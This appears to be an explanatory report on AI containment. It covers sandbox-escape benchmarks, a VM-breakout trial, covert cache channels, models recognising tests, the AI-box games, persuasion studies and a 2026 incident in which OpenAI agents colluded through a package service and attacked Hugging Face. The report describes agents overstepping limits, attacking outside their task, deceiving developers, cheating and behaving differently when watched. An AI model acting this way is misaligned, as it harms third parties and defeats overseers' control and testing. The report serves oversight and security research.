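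Each scenario contains a deliberate weakness. Four are in the orchestration software, which manages groups of containers. Eight are in the runtime, which creates and runs each container, and six are in the kernel. Some are misconfigurations, such as a container with excessive privileges. Others are bugs that developers have since fixed, the newest from 2024. Working attacks on all these weaknesses were already public, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model can discover a previously unknown vulnerability.

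### Results by difficulty

Marchand and colleagues first tested nine models, giving each five attempts at each scenario and up to 2.5 million tokens (words or fragments of words) per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did best, each escaping in about half of its attempts. A security expert rated the scenarios' difficulty from 1, for obvious misconfigurations that a specialist could exploit in under ten minutes, to 5, for kernel attacks that would take one or two hours.

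| Difficulty | Scenarios | Kind of weakness | Success of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6 | Misconfigurations and excessive privileges | Nearly every attempt |
| 3 | 7 | Excessive privileges and known bugs | 40% of attempts |
| 4–5 | 5 | Known bugs that take research or several stages to exploit | None |

The first row follows from the totals. A model that succeeds in 40% of attempts at level 3 and none above it can reach an overall rate of 50% only if it almost always solves the easy scenarios. Smaller models did much worse overall, with Claude Haiku 4.5 escaping in 18% of attempts and GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, in 16%.

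The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks because each model made only 25 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 11% in those scenarios would still fail all 25 about 5% of the time. At that rate, ten more attempts would have a 69% chance of producing at least one escape. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford far more than ten.

The successful escapes are easier to interpret. AISI based the easy scenarios on common misconfigurations, so an operator who has made one of these mistakes should expect a model of this ability to escape if it tries.

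### Budgets, hints and willingness

Across all the scenarios together, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, but individual scenarios could differ. In one, the successful attempts all used similar numbers of tokens, so the model may have needed to do a minimum amount of work to succeed. In another, the successful attempts varied widely in length, so several short attempts might do better than a long one. A test with a small budget can therefore miss an escape that the same model would make with a larger one. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the compute limit also changes how fast the leading models appear to improve.

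Marchand and colleagues also tested the models with a hint that identified the weakness. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, the hint helped both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 considerably, which suggests that finding the weakness was the main obstacle early on. With larger budgets, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard scenarios but made little difference to GPT-5. The researchers suspect that GPT-5 learned useful things by exploring its environment, and that the hint may have narrowed its search too soon.

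A low score can also reflect a model's unwillingness to continue. GPT-5.2, a later model than GPT-5, escaped in only 27% of attempts. In 92% of its failures, it stopped before using all its tokens, and about 46% of its attempts contained some refusal language, often a request for authorisation. The Claude models kept trying until they reached the token limit. An operator who reads GPT-5.2's score as a measure of the container's strength could overestimate it, because the model might escape more often if someone persuaded it to continue.

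The researchers had deliberately built the container with a known weakness, but the models also found four ways out that the researchers hadn't noticed. Two relied on default login details that came with the virtual-machine software, and two on an easier bug in the same old kernel. The researchers closed these routes before running the final tests.

### Later models solve the benchmark

Within two months of publication, Marchand and colleagues had tested several newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which escaped at least once in every scenario. Mythos Preview failed in 14 of its 90 attempts, and in all 14 the sandbox had stopped responding, usually because the model's attack had crashed it. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 31 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 32, and broken sandboxes also accounted for a large share of these failures.

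The newer models had 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original budget, so the improvement reflects both better models and more computing. Both can change after a test, so the distinction matters little to an operator who was reassured by the zeros in March.

Marchand and colleagues count crashes as failures because a crash in real use would attract attention and cut the agent off. That is reasonable if somebody investigates, but if the operator's software restarts the container and the agent, a crash only delays the agent.

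The benchmark is now too easy to distinguish the strongest models from each other. But its results don't show that these models can escape from a well-configured, fully updated container, because its designers put weaknesses in the test containers. They recommend treating ordinary container isolation as insufficient by default, and cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to use a hypervisor as a bare minimum, with further container isolation inside it.

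### Breaking out of a virtual machine

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes an attempt to get past that kind of barrier. An engineer at Trail of Bits, a security company, had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. The engineer told it to break out of an ordinary virtual machine on a Linux computer and read a protected file on the host. There were three rounds, with the engineer improving the defences after each of the first two:

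1. **The computer as it was.** The model wrote an attack on a kernel flaw that researchers had disclosed a few weeks earlier. After about an hour, the attack froze the host instead of giving the model control.
2. **With the Linux distribution's updates.** The model combined two flaws in a networking component and got out. The component's developers had already fixed one of them without labelling it as a security problem, and the distribution still supplied a vulnerable version.
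3. **With the virtual-machine software rebuilt from its latest source code.** The engineer included only the features the test needed. The model worked for about 12 hours and got out by combining three zero-days with a kernel bug whose fix had not reached the distribution.

Trail of Bits counts three escapes, but it also says the first attack "didn't land cleanly", so the model got out twice. The trial used one computer and didn't repeat each round many times, so it gives no success rate. But it shows that this model could discover new flaws and combine them, which SandboxEscapeBench didn't test.

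The computer was a somewhat easier target than a hardened server would be, because its owner had turned off the kernel's protections against processor flaws. The model tried to exploit this by reading the host's memory through the hardware, but the method was too unreliable. The model could also download code and research papers, and the engineer rebooted the machine whenever it froze. A model trying to escape unnoticed would not normally have that help.

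The engineer ran the agent on the host and gave it access to the virtual machine from there, because escape attempts were likely to crash the virtual machine. This setup could have allowed cheating, but the engineer accepted the risk because a person could inspect the finished attack to check that it really crossed the boundary.

The engineer then had the agent attack Firecracker, virtual-machine software designed for security with a small attack surface. The agent crashed the host through kernel flaws already fixed in newer versions, but it didn't escape. Trail of Bits calls Firecracker "a substantially harder target" and says the agent might have succeeded with more time, which seems fair given that this was one unsuccessful trial.

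The security writer Bruce Schneier brought the trial to a wider audience on 4 September with *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026), which introduced the trial's conclusion with the words "It won't work". Some of his readers objected that virtual machines were never designed as sandboxes, and one doubted that the model would have done as well without access to outside research. Repeating the trial offline could test that doubt. Schneier's remark goes beyond the evidence if it is meant to cover all virtual machines, since the model failed against Firecracker.

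The trial also raises doubts about SandboxEscapeBench's outer layer of containment, which can run on the same virtual-machine software that GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from. That layer may have been adequate for the models of March 2026, but anyone repeating the tests with a stronger model should check it first.

An earlier report, SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* (July 2026), describes separate work in which researchers at a company called Accomplish AI got Anthropic's Claude Cowork out of a Linux virtual machine on a Mac. According to the report, the researchers let the agent out by exploiting a Linux kernel flaw that the kernel's developers had fixed in mid-June. The case is therefore better evidence about that sandbox than about the model's ability to find a way through it. Anthropic has since made Cowork run in the cloud by default, but people who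 run it on their own computers may still be exposed.

### Agents that test their makers' walls

OpenAI has also used its own agents to test its research sandboxes. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* describes tests in which teams of agents tried to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary and communicate between sandboxes. The agents ran in small virtual machines on isolated copies of OpenAI's research systems. They had considerable help, including the source code, configuration details and documents describing possible weaknesses.

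The agents communicated between virtual machines without a network connection or a shared file that both could write to. One agent changed the contents of the processor's cache, and another detected the change by timing its own reads. The agents also found channels through shared storage, competition for processor time and a store of security certificates. These are covert channels of the kind Lampson described in 1973, and the second agent is the receiver that such a channel needs.

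In most of these tests, OpenAI had pointed the agents to the channel or given them a method of signalling. The tests therefore show that agents can operate a covert channel when asked, but are weaker evidence that they would find one unaided. Most of the channels were slow and hard to use, but even a slow channel could carry a password, and monitoring the network would not reveal the transfer.

### What one model's failure says about the next

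A successful escape proves that one configuration can fail, and that finding holds until somebody changes the configuration. When a model fails to escape, we learn only about that model with the budget and tools it had. An AISI test on a different kind of barrier shows how quickly such a result can go out of date.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. The models' task was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems, not to leave a sandbox, but they had to find their own way past controls that security specialists had designed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity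 simulation*.

AISI ran the tests with the models' safeguards disabled, no human defenders responding to the attacks, and one of the usual Windows protections turned off. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The results therefore don't show that the newer models can break into any well-defended company, and the NCSC warned against reading them that way. Still, an operator could not have predicted from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures how its successor would perform.

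The median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4. A defence that works only because attacks are slow and expensive can therefore weaken even if nobody changes it.

### Whether a model tries without being told

In all these experiments, researchers told the models to attack, so the results measure capability (what a model can do when it tries) and not inclination (how often it tries without being told). Either can increase without the other.

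Suppose a model escapes in eight out of ten attempts but tries on its own in only one run in 10,000. It would escape about eight times in 100,000 runs. A less capable model that escapes in one attempt out of ten, but tries in one run out of a hundred, would escape about 100 times. An operator who compared only their benchmark scores would choose the second model, even though it would escape more often. These rates are invented, and real ones would depend on the task and the sandbox.

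AISI had a practical reason to study what models are inclined to do, because agents in its own cyber tests had acted without authorisation against real people and organisations. In September 2026 it published a simulation of similar behaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, with the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off. A supply-chain attack reaches a target by tampering with software the target uses. In AISI's test, that software was outside the scope of the task, and nobody had asked the model to attack it.

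GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. GPT-6 Astra used fake identities to deceive simulated developers and fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. All of this took place inside the simulation, so these percentages are not rates of escape from a sandbox.

Some features of the test probably encouraged the attacks. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI first gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission to attack and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. In some of those cases, it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The older models never asked. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local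 systems were in scope, the model occasionally completed an attack. The ambiguous reply may help explain some of the attacks, but it doesn't excuse those that violated clear instructions.

The percentages also don't separate a model's willingness to attack from its skill, because they count only completed attacks. GPT-5.5 could have scored zero because it didn't try or because it tried and failed. AISI found more unauthorised attack activity of several kinds from GPT-6 Astra than from the older models, so greater skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The main limitation, according to AISI, is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

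OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, which seems to conflict with AISI's finding. Both can be true, because OpenAI's conclusion covers its alignment tests as a whole, while AISI studied one kind of situation, drawing on earlier incidents. A model can break fewer rules on average and still break more in a particular situation, and an operator whose agents often face that situation should give AISI's result more weight. OpenAI acknowledges in a 9 September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

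## Experiments on watching: models that recognise tests, and people who are persuaded

AISI worried that GPT-6 Astra had noticed it was in a simulation. The same worry applies to any sandbox for studying how a model behaves. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If that recognition changes the model's behaviour, there is an observer effect, and the results may not hold outside the sandbox.

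A model that recognises tests can misbehave much more often in real use than in testing. Suppose a model deletes files without permission in 5% of the tasks it thinks are real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see deletions in only 1% of their runs.

### Three ways to measure recognition

The most direct way to check whether a model can recognise a test is to show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI with GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The model labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. It seems to have relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. But a model that answers correctly when asked may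 not have considered the question while doing the task.

Testers can also read a model's reasoning, the text it writes before it answers. A second model, called a judge, searches this text for remarks such as "this may be a test". In alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, Williams and colleagues found such remarks in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the group of tests. In real conversations, the rate was 0.018%.

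This method misses a model that recognises a test but doesn't mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's figures for two Claude models. When AISI asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the share of runs in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model noticed fewer tests.

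The third method examines a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers fit a simple formula, called a linear probe, to these numbers to separate one kind of input from another. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, fitted probes to six models that anyone can download. Given one test prompt and one real prompt, the best probe for each model ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time. However, the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The probes may have detected that the models recognised tests without mentioning it, or they may have picked up some other difference between test questions and ordinary chat.

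To find out whether such tools detect silent recognition, researchers need to know when it occurs. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a model to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. The sign appeared in 5.0% of answers to one set of harmful requests, and in 94.3% when the instructions described the session as an evaluation. The researchers then applied probes and two other kinds of tool that read internal activity, none of which had information about the sign. None reliably picked out the marked answers, even though the model relied on fairly conspicuous cues. For now, a low reading from any of these methods is poor evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test.

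### Recognition in recent models

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of covert actions, meaning actions a model hides from the people it works for. They reported that the rate at which a model mentioned being in a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. In March 2026 OpenAI, again working with Apollo, wrote that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment tests.

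The rates have kept rising in 2026. Anthropic tests its models in simulated scenarios, then has an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity review each transcript. A judge scores the findings from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of a test seems connected to something it chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models.

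OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. His review of Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, describes an increase there too, and mixed evidence about its effect. The companies measure awareness differently, so their figures can't be used to rank the models.

Developers have already lost some outside assurance because models often recognise tests. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model so often said it was in a test.

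### Does recognition change what a model does?

Models that mention being tested often behave more safely during the test, but this is only a correlation. A model might do both because it reasons more carefully in general. To show that recognising a test causes the safer behaviour, researchers have to change whether the model recognises the test while keeping the task the same.

Apollo and OpenAI did this by editing the model's reasoning. According to the summary in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), reasoning about being in a test could reduce covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. Anthropic suppressed internal signals in Claude Opus 4.6. Suppressing one signal of test awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while suppressing other such signals, or random ones, had much smaller effects, according to a passage from the model's system card quoted on Igor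 Ivanov's shortform page. In these experiments, recognising a test made the models look safer than they otherwise would have.

The effect varies. Donnelly and colleagues review one study in which adding or removing remarks about tests had little or no effect on models that anyone can download, and another in which the direction of the effect differed between models.

A small experiment suggests that the effect of telling a model it is being tested can change from one release to the next. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered a chance to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.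 peralice calls the work very tentative. The sentence may have reduced cheating partly by hinting that somebody cared about the model's conduct, and not only by telling the model about a test.

Hints about oversight can change a model's behaviour even when nobody mentions a test. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment on ten models by researchers in India. The models followed a rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers than when told that nobody would. The average gap ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across models.

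Recognition can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test called "Respecting warnings" and in similar real programming sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their output mentioned being in a test in at least 57% of test runs and at most 23.5% of real sessions.

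The models' guesses about the purpose of the test offer a possible explanation. When a model correctly inferred that it should respect warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of runs, compared with 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted trick has a reason to ignore it. But this part of the evidence is correlational, because the researchers didn't assign the guesses and could match test runs to real sessions only approximately.

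This pattern fits eagerness to please, a less sinister explanation of the observer effect than deliberate deception. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models trained to be more eager to please became better at detecting signs of a test. Such a model would try to do what it thought the tester wanted, and might behave badly if it guessed wrong. A model hiding its intentions would instead behave well whenever it expected someone to check.

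The size of the effect is mostly unpublished for the newest models. cheema complains that the system card for Mythos 5.2 estimates neither the size nor the direction of the change. Even if a judge thinks awareness shaped a choice, we don't know what the model would have chosen without it.

### Realism and its price

One remedy is to make the test look more like real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) say that a model may recognise a test because the environment is unconvincing, for instance when a simulated tool returns an obviously fake reply, or because the task itself is suspicious. They built a close imitation of Claude Code and ran ordinary programming tasks in it. When they paired these transcripts with real ones, even the best model identified the test only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

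The models could still pick out scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues think some of this recognition may be unavoidable, because models seldom meet such high-stakes tasks in real use. They found no sabotage in the four models they tested, but warn that a model might attempt it only when highly confident that nobody would catch it.

Testers can also use more computing power to make simulations more realistic. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the model that runs the simulation drafts several versions of each step, and a copy of the model under test criticises the drafts and picks the most realistic. The researchers then showed each tested model a simulated transcript beside a real one and asked which was more realistic. A perfect imitation would be chosen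 about 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the simulated transcript 26% of the time, up from 10%, and Opus 4.8 chose it 7% of the time, up from 2%.

However, the more realistic simulations drifted further from the behaviour they were meant to test. Testing how a model reacts to a blatant order to cause harm requires somebody to give that order, which rarely happens in real offices.

OpenAI has a simpler solution for ordinary chat. Williams and colleagues take real conversations, with identifying details removed, and have the new model write the next reply. On all three of their measures, rates of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. But the method is poor at finding rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

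Agents are harder to test this way, because what they see depends on the state of other systems, and each reply from those systems has to be consistent with earlier ones. Williams and colleagues say that rebuilding them all may be infeasible, but that letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

They tried to get around this by having another model invent the tools' replies. Without further help its work was easy to spot, and a model asked to identify the real session mistook the simulated one for it only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator four kinds of help:

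- the record of the original session
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a database of earlier tool replies
- read-only access to network services

With all four, the rate rose to 49.5%, so the simulated sessions were practically indistinguishable from real ones to that model.

The first three can stay inside a sealed environment, although they may bring confidential material into it. The fourth needs an outside connection. Read-only access prevents changes at the other end, but each request still carries some information out because it has to specify what to retrieve. In OpenAI's design, the simulator makes the request, which keeps the tested model off the network, but the model's commands still influence what the simulator looks up.

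Testers can therefore ease the trade-off between realism and isolation. Good copies and recordings add realism without adding connections, until the agent does something the recordings don't cover. According to Infobae, OpenAI expects this to get harder because stronger models detect inconsistent tool replies more easily, and an environment that seemed real to one generation may look artificial to the next. Testers will then have to improve the imitation or connect the sandbox to more real systems. Realistic sandboxes also make it easier for a model to mistake a real system for a simulated one, as some did in 2026.

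### The AI-box games

A model's ability to recognise tests affects what observers learn about it. Chalmers's argument about leaks also concerns what a system can do to its observers, since he assumed that a superintelligence could persuade them to release it. People were arguing about whether this was possible before he wrote, and in 2002 one of them tried to settle the question with a game.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, had met people who were certain that nothing an AI said could persuade them to let it out. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat of at least two hours, with the sceptic as "gatekeeper", and to pay any gatekeeper who did not release him. He played Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both released him.

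Those two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky later wrote fuller rules, which *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* summarises. The AI player may not offer real bribes or make real threats. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the full two hours, and a release counts only if it is knowing and voluntary, so the AI player can't win by a trick.

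Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes, after people offered him thousands of dollars. The article *AI-box experiment* quotes his account, in which he won the first, lost the next two and stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. Others have repeated the game. Tuxedage reported two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* and proposed changes to the rules.

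The players have published the outcomes of Yudkowsky's games but not the conversations. In a July message, Yudkowsky (2002) explained that he didn't want people to read a transcript and say it wouldn't have convinced them. His reason makes sense for an argument about overconfidence, since a gatekeeper who has seen one successful appeal may wrongly think he is safe from all of them. But without the transcripts, no one can check why the gatekeepers gave in, or whether the same thing could happen in a laboratory.

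Even if every reported result is accurate, the games are weak evidence about how often people would open a sandbox. Yudkowsky won three out of five. If those were five random trials, his true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. They weren't random, because the players chose to take part and he decided when to stop. Nobody keeps a complete record of later games, and people have more reason to report a gatekeeper's surprising loss than two hours of refusals. The gatekeepers also knew that releasing a human opponent would harm nobody.

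The games do count against the claim that anyone who resolves to refuse will always refuse. A human player changed some gatekeepers' minds using only text, and a superintelligence would presumably be better at it. But the gatekeeper in the game decides alone. A comment in *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread on a gaming forum, offers prisons as a counterexample. Many prisoners presumably argue for their release, but few get out that way, because they face a system of rules and checks rather than one person who can open the door.

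### A controlled test of persuasion

There is now much better evidence about persuasion, though it comes from political arguments and charity appeals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people whom the persuaders tried to influence. The researchers registered the designs in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favourable results.

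In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI system, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in most groups. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

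| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Shift in agreement, against control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

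The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it, and no individual human's estimated effect exceeded the AI average.

In a fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after the conversation. Compared with the control group, Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by 6.6 pence.

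The AI systems seem to have won mainly by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. People mostly could not tell when a persuader's claims were false.

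This experiment supports limiting how much a sandboxed system can write to its observers. The limit made the AI less persuasive, but the slowed AI still did as well as debaters who had prepared for weeks.

### From a donor to an operator

Someone who gives away part of an unexpected £1 breaks no rule and risks nothing, whereas an operator who opens a network connection may be breaking an explicit instruction and could lose her job. The operator also knows she is dealing with an AI, may have been trained to expect manipulation, and can ask a colleague before she acts. Knowledge of the subject also helps somewhat. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

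Other differences make the operator more vulnerable. The conversations in the study lasted about ten or fifteen minutes, while an operator may work with the same system for months and come to rely on it. The system may also know more about the task than she does, so she can't easily check its reasons for requesting access. To get one more site added to the allowlist, an agent only has to persuade her to approve what looks like a routine request, not to change her politics. Users of Claude Code approved nearly all the permission requests they saw, so she may need little persuading.

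Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They also detected no effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months after the charity appeals. This decay is reassuring for elections but less so for sandboxes, because an operator can open the connection before the effect fades.

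The study also reports averages across thousands of people, but if any one of ten operators can open a sandbox alone, its security depends on the operator who is easiest to persuade. Requiring two people to approve any change helps, provided that the second checks the request independently. The persuasion results show that text from an AI can influence people, but no experiment has yet measured how often a current model could talk a trained operator into breaking such a rule.

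## How OpenAI's agents left their sandbox through a service they were allowed to use

Between May and July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got out of their sandboxes without persuading anyone to let them out. Unlike the models in the escape tests, they had not been asked to escape. In July, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, when they should have been working separately on a security test.

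Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One was OpenAI's technical report on what had happened to its systems. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examined what the agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July, and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to review about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them.

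### One shared service

OpenAI gave each training or test run its own container, with a command line and other tools, and controlled the container's network access separately. Many runs had no direct internet access. OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog, and the containers fetched software packages from it instead of contacting public registries.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that Artifactory itself needed the internet to download those packages. The containers also shared one login for Artifactory, which doesn't hide one user's activity from another. So an agent that could control Artifactory's requests could reach the internet, and agents that could write to Artifactory could communicate with each other.

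Some runs also had a second service, WebCache, which let agents read web pages under central controls.

### From a note to administrator access

The message board began on 12 May, during a training run, when an agent's task required a file from a protein database that the agent couldn't reach. It saved a note in Artifactory asking any other agent with the file to upload it. By the next day other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. The board was a storage channel in Lampson's terms, and the agents used it with the login details OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw.

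On 26 May, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to make it send requests to outside addresses for them. They had learned part of the method from the board. On the same day, agents in an unrelated run used WebCache to set up a relay on Hugging Face, with access tokens that some Hugging Face users had left exposed online. OpenAI found no evidence that this relay contributed to the July attack.

On 26 June, agents taking a test called ExploitGym exploited another flaw and became administrators of Artifactory. In the test, an agent must use a specified vulnerability in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to the test and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop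 the run.

Heavy agent activity continued for another week, until it took Artifactory offline on 4 July. Responders then discovered that agents had taken over the service. The responders replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the board, withdrew the shared login details from new runs, and blocked the flaws they knew about. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Tests resumed on 7 July.

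### Six days in July

Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached an outside website through the new copy of Artifactory. That afternoon, an agent found it could create folders there without logging in. About seven hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible, it created a folder whose name was a request for help.

Within three hours of that message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board by 13 July and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small share took part. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some agents later signed their messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation.

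On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its container. A second agent did the same and then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent got out by exploiting flaws in Artifactory instead. The same day, agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without a login, and used it as a base for later attacks.

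On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset. When a Hugging Face server processed the file, it exposed confidential information, including the server's own credentials. By that afternoon, agents could run commands on Hugging Face's servers. The agents eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model that OpenAI used only internally, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

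The attack began to wind down before anyone at OpenAI noticed it. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but think an outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Three days later, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by AI agents and said the company didn't know which model they used. The company later published a timeline of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Messages on the agents' board peaked that same day.

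Hugging Face built its timeline from logs on a code sandbox the agents had used, while Wijk and colleagues worked from OpenAI's records. The match between their accounts is therefore good evidence for the sequence of events in July. It doesn't corroborate OpenAI's account of May and June, which depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own records.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, when agents were attacking the company's own research systems. Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. By then agents had used a known kernel flaw to escape from a container and gained control of the machine running it. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the attack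 when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials.

### Why the agents looked for a way out

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

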